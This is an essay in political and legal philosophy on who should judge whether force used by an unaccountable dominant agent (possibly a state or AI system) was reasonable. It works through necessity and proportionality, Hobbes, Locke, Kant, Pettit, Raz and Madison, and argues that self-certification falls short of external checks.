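# Who judges whether a dominant agent's force is reasonable

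## What it takes to judge whether force was reasonable

Most legal systems, and most philosophers who write on self-defence, allow people to use force against a threat as long as the force is necessary and the harm it does is not excessive. *Reasonable force* is force that meets both conditions, judged on stated facts or beliefs. In ordinary life, someone other than the user of the force judges whether it was reasonable. A shopkeeper who shoots a burglar has to explain the shooting to the police and perhaps to a jury, and this arrangement works because the state is stronger than the shopkeeper.

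A *dominant agent* is a person, group, state or AI system that no other party can stop or punish. Under an old legal maxim, no one may judge their own case, but when a dominant agent uses force, its own judgement may be the only one that has any effect. Political philosophers have worried about this for centuries, and it also comes up in arguments about war, policing and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

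### A strike or a blockade

Suppose a dominant agent believes that a certain facility has a 5% chance of causing 10,000 deaths. The agent can strike the facility, which would end the risk and kill 100 people. Or it can blockade the facility, which would remove 80% of the risk and kill 5. (The numbers are invented.)

If nobody acts, the facility poses a 5% chance of 10,000 deaths, or 500 expected deaths. The strike prevents all 500 but kills 100 people, for a net 400 lives saved. The blockade prevents 400 and kills 5, for a net 395, so the strike is slightly better. If the true chance is 1%, the facility causes only 100 expected deaths. The strike then kills as many people as it saves, while the blockade still saves a net 75.

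| Chance of disaster | Expected deaths if nobody acts | Net lives saved by strike | Net lives saved by blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 795 |
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 395 |
| 4% | 400 | 300 | 315 |
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 75 |

The strike kills 95 more people than the blockade but removes the last fifth of the risk, which is worth 2,000 lives multiplied by the chance of disaster. The two options are therefore equal when that chance is 4.75%. It is hard to imagine an intelligence service that could reliably tell a 5% risk of this kind from a 4% one. Yet which option is better depends on that difference, and only the agent has the estimate.

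The table does not show that the strike would be permissible at 5%, because neither law nor ethics simply adds up deaths. One reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), is that people who have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed keep that right even when killing them would do some good. Killing them can therefore be justified as the lesser evil only if the good achieved is substantially greater than the harm caused.

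The estimate is also hard to check afterwards. If 5% is right, 19 times out of 20 the facility would have killed nobody. Investigators might learn from the ruins what it was making, but they would still have to guess what would have happened next. All defensive force has this problem to some degree, because the defender acts before the attack lands. Alexander (2011) complained in *Self-Defense* that almost none of the large literature said how probable an attack must be before someone may act against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as revised in September 2026, now notes a growing literature on uncertainty, though most of the debate still concerns what defenders may do given the true facts.

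### Necessity and proportionality

Force is *proportionate* if the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents. It is *necessary* if no less harmful means would have served the legitimate aim. Force can meet either requirement and fail the other. If a flamethrower is the only way to stop someone from slapping you, using it is necessary but disproportionate. Killing a would-be murderer is proportionate to the threat, but it is unnecessary if you could stop the attack by breaking an arm.

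The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff has argued for treating necessity as part of proportionality in the ethics of war. In a reply, Uniacke keeps them separate because they call for different kinds of judgement. Judging whether force is necessary mostly means predicting what will happen if we try something gentler, while judging whether it is proportionate means comparing values. Suppose children are overheating in a locked car, and a rescuer can break the window with somebody's antique war club or with a house brick that works just as well. Saving the children is worth far more than the club, but the rescuer should still use the brick because there is no need to risk the club.

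The facility is a harder case than the car because the blockade achieves less than the strike. Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) points out that this is usual in war, where the alternatives often achieve fewer of the same goods and sometimes bring risks of their own. The rule "use the least harmful means that works" is unclear when the means work to different degrees.

Seth Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) defines necessity for such cases. Suppose a defender has a 0.9 chance of surviving by shooting an attacker dead, and a 0.5 chance by disarming her, which would break a rib. A rule that always demands the gentler option gives no weight to the defender's life. A rule that lets the defender take the most effective proportionate option would allow the killing even if disarming her had a 0.85 chance of success. Any fixed threshold in between faces similar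 counterexamples. Lazar concludes that a defender may impose an extra risk of harm only if doing so reduces the risk to the victims by a large enough additional amount. He also weights harms morally, so harm to a bystander counts for more than harm to the attacker.

On Lazar's account, proportionality compares each option with doing no harm, while necessity also compares the options with one another. In the facility case, at 5%, the strike kills 100 people to avert 500 expected deaths compared with doing nothing. That is five to one, the same ratio as in the trolley problem, where a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Compared with the blockade, the strike kills 95 more people to avert 100 more expected deaths, which is barely better than one to one. At 1%, killing those 95 people averts only 20 more expected deaths. An agent that publishes only the comparison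 with doing nothing will look much more reasonable than it was.

Whether force was necessary also depends on whose information counts. Lazar imagines a defender who shoots an attacker dead without knowing about a hidden button that would have raised a barrier between them. The killing was unnecessary given all the facts but necessary on the defender's evidence, and Lazar thinks the second sense matters most for justifying defence. Otherwise almost no killing in self-defence would be justified, since a perfectly placed shot could nearly always have disabled the attacker instead. The test is therefore what a reasonable agent with the defender's evidence would have judged, and American courts judge the police from a similar standpoint. This seems right as ethics, but an outsider needs the defender's evidence to apply the test, and a dominant agent can refuse to hand it over.

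### Four powers inside one decision

Deciding whether force was reasonable involves four separate powers: writing the standard, finding the facts, applying the standard to the facts, and enforcing the result. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who divides accountability in nearly the same way but combines formulating and applying standards. It is easy to treat the four powers as one because ordinary courts and police forces hold them all on the public's behalf. But a party that holds just one can often settle the outcome.

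Even if everyone accepts the 5% estimate, whoever writes the standard can affect whether the strike is judged reasonable. "Necessary", as Uniacke observes, is short for "necessary for something". If the legitimate aim is to end the risk, only the strike achieves it. If the aim is to bring the risk below 2%, the blockade is enough, since it leaves 1%. Whoever writes the standard also sets the weights. If each person the agent kills counts twice, because they are bystanders, the blockade wins by 390 to 300. If each counts as a fifth of a life, because they are accomplices in a planned massacre, the strike wins by 80 to 79 even if the estimated risk is 1% rather than 5%.

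Private companies already hold this power over some of their own conduct. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) analyses 27 interviews with AI professionals about accountability. One interviewee, a platform governance researcher, pointed out that online platforms write the rules on what counts as a breach, and doubted that anyone could rely on such rules to hold the companies to account.

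Control of the facts can matter even more. In a 1931 speech recorded by the quotation archive WIST, US Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes imagined an unscrupulous administrator who asks only to find the facts and adds, "I care little who lays down the general principles." In the facility case, such an administrator would only need to write 5% where an honest analyst would write 4%.

Which options were available is also a matter of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a defender who destroys a Taser during an attack and then has only a gun left. Shooting the attacker seems unlikely to count as necessary. Similarly, a state that scrapped its patrol ships the year before it used force could truthfully report that no blockade was possible, and a judge would have to know about the ships to object.

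Even agreed facts leave the standard to apply. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court dealt with two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten the cabin boy. The jury, as Uniacke retells the case, accepted that the sailors would otherwise have died before rescue came, and that the boy would have died well before them. The court still rejected the claim that the killing was the lesser evil. Lord Coleridge, who delivered the judgment, asked: "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" His objection was that the sailors' principle would leave the decision to the person who stood to profit from it. (The judges were partly writing the standard as they applied it, which courts often do.)

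Similarly, in the facility case, even if everyone agreed on the 5% and on Lazar's definition, somebody would still have to decide whether averting 100 expected deaths justifies inflicting 95 more. Lazar offers no formula for this and calls the trade-off "unstructured". Two honest judges would probably sometimes disagree, so the verdict can depend on who judges.

Enforcement determines whether the verdict has any effect. A tribunal might write the standard, find the facts and rule that the strike was unjustified, but if nobody can enforce the ruling, the agent can still strike the next facility on the same sort of evidence.

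One power alone is not always enough to change the judgment. If everyone agreed that the risk was 50%, the strike would come out 905 lives ahead of the blockade, and it would still rank first if its victims were counted twice. The powers matter most in close cases, but whoever finds the facts also has a large say in which cases look close.

*Self-certification* is an agent's own declaration that its conduct met the required standard, where that declaration settles the matter. When the shopkeeper says that the shooting was reasonable, the jury treats the statement as evidence, whereas a dominant agent's statement can serve as the verdict. The agent may be sincere and even correct, since it may well know more about the facility than anyone else does, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

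### Judges who cannot enforce

Accountability is missing here. In a standard account, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning the court, parliament or other body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

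A dominant agent, by definition, faces no formal consequences. Others also cannot insist that it explain itself, so it may do so this year and stop next year. A forum can still ask questions and pass judgement for as long as the agent allows, but it cannot compel answers and must rely on whatever evidence it can get. Bovens calls an account given with no possibility of sanction "non-committal provision of information" and does not count it as accountability.

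Grant and Keohane (2005) argue similarly in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*. They add that the prospect of sanctions can restrain the powerful in advance, even though the judging comes afterwards. A dominant agent choosing between the strike and the blockade faces no such prospect. They also would not accept the strike itself as a way of "holding the facility's owners accountable". Unilateral force is not accountability in their sense, because accountability requires the parties to generally recognise both the standards and the authority that judges by them as legitimate.

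However, Bovens also counts informal consequences, such as the bad publicity that wrecked the career of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner. An agent that nobody can punish might still mind being despised, which would give other people some influence over it for as long as it cared.

An actor may also face no consequences because no court can sue or jail it, as with an AI system without legal personhood. Nguyen and colleagues call this "sanction incapacity". It doesn't show that the actor is strong, since a weak program that anyone can switch off has it too, though people can usually pursue that program's owner.

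According to *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, people holding power to account need information and the ability to impose sanctions. Both are missing when an agent has no judge, but a judge without enforcement powers can still supply the information. Ombudsmen do this in many countries. They investigate agencies, expose mismanagement and recommend changes, and, as Bovens explains, they leave enforcement to a parliament that can put pressure on the minister.

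No institution can hold a dominant agent to account the way a parliament can hold a government to account, so a finding against the agent has to work in other ways. Suppose an outside panel reads the intelligence on the facility and reports that it supported an estimate of 1%, not the agent's 5%. The agent faces no penalty, but other states learn what sort of evidence it acts on, and if it sincerely wanted to act reasonably, it learns that it made a mistake. Both benefits depend on the panel seeing evidence that the agent hasn't selected. If the agent chooses the files, it still controls the fact-finding, and the panel may end up endorsing the 5%.

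## Hobbes, Locke and Kant on judging one's own use of force

### From a Roman decree to Bonham's Case

A Roman imperial decree of AD 376 forbade people to judge their own cases, on the grounds that it is very unfair to let anyone pass sentence on their own affairs. Yale (1974) quotes this reasoning in *Iudex in Propria Causa*, a history of this principle in English law. Justinian's lawyers kept the decree when they compiled his Code in the sixth century. The Digest, a companion collection of Roman legal writings, applies the same idea to a judge who stands to inherit from one of the litigants, and the parties must then find another judge.

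Medieval English lawyers thought that a judgment needed at least three people: a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge. But they allowed exceptions. Kings let some abbots hold courts, in a few cases even for lawsuits to which the abbot was a party. In 1457 Chief Justice Prisot defended this by saying that the law presumed the abbot would be impartial, and that the royal judges could take the case back if he wasn't. So the exception relied on a stronger court above the abbot. Being the only judge available was no excuse. Yale recounts that the Mayor of Hereford was taken into custody for hearing a case in which he had a stake, although the court's charter made him its sole judge.

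The most famous English case on the maxim is *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610). Thomas Bonham had a Cambridge degree and began practising medicine in London in 1606. The College of Physicians, which licensed doctors there, examined him, judged him incompetent and fined him £5. He carried on, telling the college that it had no authority over Cambridge doctors, and its officers, called censors, imprisoned him. Bonham sued them for false imprisonment and won. Sir Edward Coke, Chief Justice of the Common Pleas, reported the decision.

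Most of Coke's five reasons on the main point concern the wording of the college's charter. He read it as letting the censors jail doctors for practising badly but not for practising without a licence. His fourth reason is the maxim that no one should be a judge in his own cause. The censors passed sentence, issued the summons and took half of the fine, which made them judges, ministers and parties at once. This objection would hold even if Bonham had been a terrible doctor and the censors had examined him fairly.

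Coke added that judges could treat an Act of Parliament as void if it was "against common right and reason". Modern scholars tend to read this as strict interpretation of a badly drafted statute, according to Yale, though Hobart, another chief justice of the period, wrote plainly that an Act making a man judge in his own case was void. English lawyers gradually abandoned the idea, but American lawyers took it up. James Otis used the case in 1761 to attack a British statute on search warrants, according to the encyclopedia entry *Bonham's Case 8 Coke 113b (1610)*. James Madison later used the maxim to defend the American constitution, and the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has since attacked the maxim.

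Bonham got his remedy because a court could overrule the college. The maxim gives no guidance when there is no such court. Yale mentions a medieval legend in which a church council heard that Pope Marcellinus had offered incense to pagan gods. The council would not judge the head of the Church, so it told him to judge himself in its presence. In the legend he condemns himself, but if he had refused, the council would have had no way to resolve the case.

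### Hobbes's two arguments

Thomas Hobbes made the maxim one of his laws of nature, the rules that reason recommends to people who want peace. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he writes that even people willing to follow these rules will disagree about whether someone did a certain thing and whether it was against the law. Unless they agree to accept the ruling of a third person, an arbitrator, they are "as far from peace as ever".

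Hobbes gives two arguments against letting a party to a dispute judge it. The first is that we have to presume everyone acts for their own benefit, so nobody can trust a party's ruling. (He says the same of any outsider who would get more profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory, which he calls an "unavoidable bribe".) The second argument applies even if a party would be a perfectly good judge. Fairness gives both sides the same benefits, so if one side may judge, the other may too. There are then two verdicts, and the dispute remains unresolved.

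The second argument is more interesting because it applies even when both sides are honest. In the facility case, suppose the dominant agent's analysts put the chance of disaster at 5% and the owners' analysts, who are equally scrupulous, put it at 1%. If the agent may act on its own estimate, the owners may act on theirs, and they will want to shoot down the agent's planes.

However, this argument assumes that the two sides are equals. A better judge might deny that the other side is entitled to judge. Hobbes considers a version of this objection, since Aristotle had thought that the wise should command. He replies that almost everyone would rather govern themselves, and that people who think themselves wise seldom win when they fight people who distrust their wisdom. He adds that even if nature had made people unequal, they would have to make peace on equal terms because nobody would accept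 any others.

That reply is partly about fighting strength. A dominant agent would win the fight, so it has no need to offer equal terms. Hobbes accepts this consequence. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, he derives God's right to rule from "irresistible power" rather than from the fact that God created us. He adds that if any human being had possessed such power, there would have been no reason for that person not to rule everyone else at their own discretion. Anyone who uses Hobbes to argue against self-certification therefore has to leave out chapter 31.

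### Why Hobbes leaves the sovereign unjudged

Since no human being is irresistible, people have to create a power strong enough to keep the peace, which they do by agreeing with one another to obey a sovereign, either one person or an assembly. When a subject complains about the sovereign, the sovereign judges its own case. Hobbes defends this in chapter 18 of the same book, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*.

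Hobbes argues that the subjects make their agreement with each other. The sovereign promises them nothing and so can't break a promise to them. If it had made a promise, and a subject alleged a breach that the sovereign denied, nobody could decide between them and they would be back to fighting. Each subject has also authorised everything the sovereign does, and a person who complains about an act they authorised is complaining about themselves. Hobbes grants that a sovereign can commit "iniquity" but denies that it can do its subjects an injustice.

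Hobbes also argues that whoever has a right to an end has a right to the means. The sovereign's job is peace and defence, so the sovereign judges what peace and defence require, even before anyone has attacked. In the facility case, Hobbes would let the sovereign write the standard, estimate the risk and choose the strike. In chapter 29 he adds that a judge with the power to punish the sovereign would be the real sovereign, who would need a judge in turn, and so on without end.

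The regress assumes that judges must be ranked one above another, but two bodies could instead check each other, each supreme in some matters. Hobbes thought this arrangement would lead to war, and blamed the English Civil War on the belief that the King, the Lords and the Commons shared sovereign power. But a single civil war is weak evidence, and many states have since divided power for long periods without one.

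The argument from authorisation requires people to have agreed to something. Hobbes counts even a promise that a conqueror extracts from the defeated as agreement. An agent that acts without asking anybody for a promise can't use the argument.

Hobbes knew that readers would find the position of such subjects miserable. He answered that civil war is far worse, and that rulers gain nothing by weakening their people, whose vigour is the source of the rulers' own "strength and glory". The second argument is reassuring only while the ruler needs the people. A ruler who lives on oil revenue and hires foreign troops has much less reason to keep the people vigorous.

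Hobbes leaves subjects one liberty. If the sovereign tries to kill them, they do no wrong by fighting back, as Varden explains in *Leaving the State of Nature*. But this liberty doesn't make them judges of the sovereign, who may still have had the right to order their execution.

### Locke's reply

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke also begins with people who have no government, a condition he and Hobbes call the state of nature. But in Locke's version, a moral law already forbids them to harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions. Since no officials exist to enforce this law, everyone may punish offenders, as severely as it takes to leave them worse off than if they had obeyed it.

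In section 13, Locke considers the objection that this makes people judges in their own cases, who will favour themselves and their friends and, in anger, punish others too harshly. He agrees that a man unjust enough to injure his brother will hardly be just enough to condemn himself for it, and that government is the right remedy. But he reminds his opponents that "absolute monarchs are but men". If the trouble with the state of nature is that people judge their own cases, he argues, letting one man command a multitude and still judge his own case doesn't solve it. In the state of nature nobody has to submit to another person's unjust will, and anyone who misjudges "is answerable for it to the rest of mankind".

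Locke's *Second Treatise* (sections 124 to 126) lists three things missing from the state of nature. The first is a settled, known law. The law of nature is plain enough to anyone who studies it, but people haven't studied it or have an interest in misreading it. The second is an impartial judge with authority. Without one, people judge for themselves, and they are too heated about their own cases and too careless about everyone else's. The third, often missing, is the power to carry out a just sentence, because offenders fight back and punishing them is dangerous. Together, these gaps cover all four powers involved in deciding whether force was reasonable.

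Political society fills the gaps, but an absolute prince doesn't fill them for a subject with a complaint against him, because the two have no common authority to appeal to. Locke concludes in section 90 that such a prince is still in the state of nature with his subjects. He adds in section 91 that they are worse off than in the ordinary state of nature, because they have lost the liberty to judge and defend their own rights while facing a man with flatterers and an army. Locke jokes in section 93 that people who accept this bargain take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions.

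Hobbes could reply that an absolute ruler protects people from one another. Locke thinks the ruler is the greater danger. In section 137 he says that he would rather face the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men than that of one man who commands 100,000. This seems right if the separate men can restrain one another, but doubtful if they have all started fighting. Locke doesn't have to win this comparison, though, because he offers a third option, a government that is itself under the law. Hobbes's case against that option is mostly the regress argument, that anyone who judges the ruler would need a judge in turn.

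A robber who misjudges his rights is "answerable to the rest of mankind" in the sense that his victim, or anyone else who hears about it, may punish him. With ten armed friends he can defeat the victim but probably not the whole district, whereas a dominant agent can defeat everyone. The dominant agent remains answerable in the sense that people would not wrong it by punishing it, but nobody is able to do so.

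Locke also considers what people may do before anyone dominates them. In section 17 he says that anyone who tries to get another person into his absolute power puts himself in a state of war with that person, even if he hasn't yet hurt them, because they have reason to expect that he will use them as he pleases once he can. The same reasoning lets a traveller kill a thief who only wants his money, "let his pretence be what it will". On this view people may use force to stop a bid for dominance, however kind the bidder's stated plans. But this also makes them judges in their own case. Two rival powers could each sincerely decide that the other was making such a bid, and Locke's argument would then permit each to attack first.

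### Appealing to heaven against an agent nobody can resist

Locke gives people with no judge on earth a last resort, which he calls an "appeal to heaven". His example in section 21 is Jephthah, a commander in the Book of Judges who had a dispute with the Ammonites that no court could hear. Jephthah called on God to judge between the two peoples and led out his army. Appealing to heaven therefore means fighting, knowing that you will have to answer to God for your decision.

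In section 168, Locke applies this to a ruler who abuses discretionary powers. If the people have no earthly judge, they may appeal to heaven whenever they think the cause important enough. Locke doesn't expect constant rebellion, because people won't act until the majority feel the harm and are tired of it. In sections 240 to 242, he says the people shall judge whether a ruler has betrayed their trust, just as anyone who appoints a trustee may judge the trustee's work. If the ruler refuses to accept them as umpire, the only appeal left is to heaven, and each person has to decide whether to make it.

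So Locke's final answer also lets a party judge its own case. He defends this by arguing that large numbers of people usually rebel only after a long series of abuses. That is plausible as a generalisation, but in any particular revolt the ruler will dispute that it applies.

Against an agent that really can't be resisted, the fighting involved in Locke's appeal to heaven is hopeless. Locke believed in an actual judge in heaven, and for readers who share his belief no agent is dominant in the end. Other readers can at least say that they obey out of fear and have no duty to obey, and people who think this may refuse to help. Their refusal could hurt an agent that needs soldiers and clerks, as most tyrants in history probably have, though such an agent isn't quite irresistible.

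Dominance may also end. Locke says in section 176 of the Second Treatise that the descendants of a conquered people may repeat their appeal until they recover their rights, so a judgement that has no effect now could matter in fifty years.

In the same section Locke warns that the right must be worth the trouble of appealing. Suppose a revolt would kill 1,000 people. If it has no chance of success, it saves nobody and is hard to justify as necessary or proportionate. If it has a 1% chance of saving 200,000 lives, it saves 2,000 in expectation and may be justified. An appeal to heaven therefore makes most sense for people who suspect that the agent is slightly weaker than it looks. Daniel Statman's *On the Success Condition for Legitimate Self-Defense* (2008) argues that even hopeless resistance can be justified as a defence of the victims' honour, as in the Warsaw Ghetto uprising. That would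 give the victims a reason to fight, but it would not give the agent any more reason to judge its own force carefully.

### Kant on judges with good characters

Hobbes and Locke both base their arguments on people being biased, quarrelsome and badly informed. This suggests that a sufficiently fair and knowledgeable agent could be trusted to judge its own case. Immanuel Kant disagrees, arguing in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797) that a condition without public authority is defective "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". The philosopher Arthur Ripstein reconstructs the argument in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of his *Force and Freedom* (2009).

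Kant starts from everyone's innate right to freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* quotes his definition of freedom as "independence from being constrained by another's choice", so far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everybody. A law can constrain you without making you less free in this sense, as long as it is everyone's law and not somebody's private decision. Ripstein argues that without public institutions there are only private decisions, and that this causes three problems.

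The first is making rules. If you fence off some unowned land, everyone else is supposed to have a duty to keep out, even while you are away. Kant argues that your decision could create this duty only if everyone had authorised a rule allowing people to acquire land in this way. He calls the source of such authority an omnilateral will, meaning a will that represents everyone, and his remedy is a legislature.

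The philosopher John Simmons objects that we change one another's situations all the time without anyone's authority. You might take the last free public tennis court, or buy a rare stamp that others were saving up for. Ripstein replies that the tennis court already depends on public rules, and that the sale of the stamp creates no new duty, because the other collectors already had a duty not to take it from its previous owner. Fencing the land does create a new duty. A dominant agent would also be trying to create one if it announced that nobody may run a facility with more than a 2% chance of disaster. The rule might be excellent, but on Kant's view the facilities' owners have no duty to obey it just because the agent announced it.

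The second problem is enforcement. Even if everyone agrees about who owns what, you put your belongings at my disposal if you respect my property with no assurance that I will respect yours. Hobbes saw this as a practical problem, since nobody wants to keep a bargain first and then be cheated. Ripstein says that for Kant the problem is moral, because nobody may force you to serve another person's purposes one-sidedly. You have no duty to assume that your neighbour will leave your property alone, even if they would in fact do so. The remedy is an executive that enforces everyone's rights and gives people back what they have lost. A dominant agent that makes others disarm and offers only its word in return gives them no assurance that their rights will be respected.

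The remaining problem is how to apply rules to cases. A rule can't fully determine its own application, because a second rule about how to apply it would need a third, and so on. Someone has to use judgement, and honest people will judge differently. Varden imagines two experienced anglers who reach a mountain lake at the same moment and want the same spot. There is no uniquely correct answer about who should have it, but they need an answer that isn't just one angler's say-so, and a court can provide it. Ripstein stresses that the highest court can make mistakes. Its decision is final because it has public authority to decide for everyone.

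The most important application to the use of force is self-defence. Kant thinks that your right to your own body, unlike your right to land, exists without any public act, and that you may defend yourself without anyone's permission. But two people can each believe in good faith that the other is attacking. Without a court, neither has to defer to the other, and Ripstein concludes that there is no answer to who was the aggressor beyond what seems right to each of them. Where there are courts, a person who claims self-defence has to establish it, and if the court rejects the claim, that person was an aggressor.

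This claim is too strong for some cases. A gunman who fires into a crowd is an aggressor whether or not there are any courts. Ripstein says that someone who "disagrees" with the ban on murder needs to be met with force, not argument. The claim is more convincing in cases like the facility, where the parties agree that force may be used against serious threats but disagree about whether the facility is one. Better intelligence would make the agent's estimate more accurate but would not oblige the owners to accept it. If the owners shot down the planes in the honest belief that their facility was safe, each side would believe it was defending itself.

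Kant's view of who judges the state is close to Hobbes's. He denies that the people have a right to rebel, because nobody could decide whether they or the sovereign were right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant exempts the head of state from coercion. Citizens may criticise in print, parliament may refuse funds, and individuals may disobey orders that conflict with "inner morality", but nobody may remove the sovereign by force. If a revolution succeeds anyway, its leaders acquire the right to rule.

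A dominant agent that tried to get authority that way would face Kant's objection to despotism. He calls a government despotic if the same ruler makes and enforces the laws, because the ruler is then passing off a private will as the public will. Ripstein says it may be prudent to obey an executive that no law constrains, but its use of force is only another private choice. Kant does allow a person to force others out of the state of nature and into a civil constitution, but they must enter it "along with him". An agent that forces everyone else under the law while staying outside it doesn't meet this condition.

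### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, a contemporary philosopher in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party), also thinks that good character doesn't solve the problem. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as the absence of domination. *Domination* means being subject to a power that can interfere with you at its own discretion, whether or not it does. His standard example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. Pettit thinks this slave is obviously not free, though he would be if freedom were just the absence of interference. The slave goes where he likes only because the master happens to let him, and he has good reason to watch the master's moods and stay in his favour.

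On this account, a dominant agent that judges its own force dominates people even if it judges well and never uses force. It would help if the people affected controlled the agent through laws and institutions that force it to take account of their interests. Ripstein notes that Pettit wants governments to divide their powers because divided power is harder to use arbitrarily. For Kant, however, the division is part of what makes an act the state's act, and would be needed even if nobody were tempted to abuse power.

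An example in Matthew Kramer's *The Quality of Freedom* (2003) tests Pettit's view on almost exactly this point. Kramer imagines a giant, far stronger and cleverer than his neighbours, who could easily rule them but hates the idea and prefers to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant's existence does not make his neighbours less free if there is next to no chance that he will take over. Pettit replies that probability is the wrong thing to look at. If a low probability of interference were enough for freedom, slaves could make themselves free by flattering their masters, since flattery makes interference less likely.

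The reply works well against the flattering slave, who has to arrange his life around the master. It works less well against the giant, whose neighbours may hardly think about him. But they can ignore him only because they know his character. Kramer can stipulate it, while the neighbours would have to infer it, and it is hard to see how they could be so sure about a being much cleverer than they are.

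Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) raises another difficulty. Enough of your fellow citizens, acting together, could always overpower you, and the same people would have to enforce any law that protected you from them. If the mere ability to interfere is domination, nobody can be free. Republicans can answer that an unorganised crowd isn't an agent and can't decide anything. If they are right, a dominant agent is a worse threat than an equally strong crowd, because the agent can decide to strike at any time.

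### The benevolent and accurate judge

The best objection to all this is that accuracy saves lives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dominant agent with good aims considers 100 uses of force justified and is right about 90 of them. A tribunal reviews them beforehand and gets 80% of cases right, with errors independent of the agent's. It will stop 8 of the 10 bad uses, but also 18 of the 90 good ones. Giving it a veto is worthwhile only if a wrongful use of force is more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrongly blocked one. If the agent is right 99 times in 100, that figure rises to about 25. As the agent gets more accurate, insisting on a less accurate judge begins to look like sacrificing lives for a principle.

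Joseph Raz develops this thought into a theory in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his service conception, an authority's job is to help people do what they already have reason to do. Normally someone has authority over you if you would act on those reasons better by following their instructions than by working everything out yourself. A walker crossing a minefield, for example, should follow the engineer who has the map. The walker should also let the engineer's instructions replace their own calculations, because someone who follows the instructions only when they seem right will do no better than someone without a map. Richard Arneson draws a political conclusion in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), arguing that any right a person has to a share of power depends on the results of their having it.

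Kantians reply that being right doesn't in itself give someone authority. As David Estlund writes in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Stephen Darwall makes a similar point against Raz with the example of a financial expert. You might save more for your retirement if you treated the expert's advice as binding, but this wouldn't entitle the expert to demand that you save, or to hold you responsible if you didn't.

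Raz's defenders can fairly say that retirement savings are a poor comparison, because only the saver suffers from a bad choice. In the facility case other people die. If the owners would stop endangering them by following the agent's instructions, "you aren't my boss" is a weak excuse. (In later work Raz excepted matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. Running a facility that may kill 10,000 people is presumably not one of them.)

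But the objection supports the claim that the agent may use force, or that others should go along with it, much better than the claim that the agent's finding settles whether the force was reasonable. A passer-by who drags a child off a railway line needs no authority to do it, and an agent that correctly saw a 50% risk might need none to strike. The families of the dead could still reasonably ask for someone else to judge the strike. Raz's view allows this, since he thinks an authority's instructions replace our reasons for acting but leave us free to think the authority is mistaken.

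He also distinguishes large mistakes from clear ones. If someone adds up thirty whole numbers and gets a fraction, the mistake is clear even if it is tiny. A whole-number total might be off by thousands, and nobody would know without redoing the sum. An agent that put the facility's risk at 5% when the evidence supported 1% would be making a large mistake that isn't clear. People who had agreed to disobey only when the agent was clearly wrong would still obey it.

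Raz's argument also requires the agent to be more reliable than the alternatives. The example assumed the 90% figure, but in practice people could learn how reliable the agent was only by examining its past cases with evidence it didn't control. They would also have to keep examining new cases, because the agent might change. The agent's own verdicts couldn't prove its reliability, since people would have to assume it was reliable to accept them as proof. An *external check* is a party outside the agent's control that can examine its conduct and impose consequences. Nobody can impose consequences on a dominant agent, but a supporter of Raz still has good reason to want the examination.

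This reply would fail if people somehow had excellent independent evidence that the agent was accurate and would stay so. The disagreement would then be about values. Raz's side must assume that, in cases like this, getting the right answer matters more than who gives it. They must also assume that there is a right answer, which is doubtful when the choice is as close as the one between the strike and the blockade.

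The Kantian must hold that another person's private choice can't bind you, however good it is, and that this can't be weighed against lives saved. The Kantian must also hold that public institutions can represent everyone, which seems the weaker premise. To a minority that loses every vote, parliament may look like another private will backed by an army. Pettit needs only the more modest premise that the people affected have enough control over the power above them. But he must also hold that uncontrolled power is bad even if nobody ever uses it, and Kramer's example of the giant makes some readers doubt that.

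Neither Kant nor Pettit explains how a well-meaning dominant agent could free people from depending on its goodwill while it remains dominant. It could set up a court and promise to obey it. But if it could also close the court whenever it liked, people would still depend on its goodwill, as the slave would if the kindly master appointed a judge to hear complaints. To meet Kant's and Pettit's demands, it would have to make itself unable to overrule the court, and it would then no longer be dominant.

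## Checks and balances, from Madison to Vermeule

One way to give up dominance is to divide power among several bodies, each strong enough to stop the others. James Madison defended such a plan in 1787 and 1788, while Americans were deciding whether to ratify the US Constitution. His essays appeared in New York newspapers under the pen name Publius, in the series that became *The Federalist*.

### Madison's two essays

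In *The Federalist 10* (1787), Madison defines a faction as any group of citizens, even a majority, who share a passion or interest that conflicts with other citizens' rights or with the lasting interests of the community. He repeats the maxim that no one should judge their own cause and extends it from judges to lawmakers. A legislature that votes on a law about private debts is deciding a dispute between creditors and debtors. Its members are creditors and debtors themselves, so the larger side will probably win. Taxes are an even greater temptation, because every shilling that the majority shifts onto the minority is "a shilling saved to their own pockets".

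Wise rulers might settle such disputes fairly, but Madison warns that they "will not always be at the helm". He also sees no way of getting rid of factions without either abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions, so he looks for ways to limit the harm. The majority can outvote a minority faction. A majority faction is more dangerous, and Madison doubts that morality or religion will hold it back, since they restrain people less when more of them act together. His remedy is a large country. It contains more interests, so any one of them is less likely to command a majority. People who do share an unjust aim will also find it harder to learn how many they are and to trust one another. (He hasn't entirely given up on good character. He expects a large republic to have more good candidates for office, though he admits that schemers may win elections and then betray the voters.)

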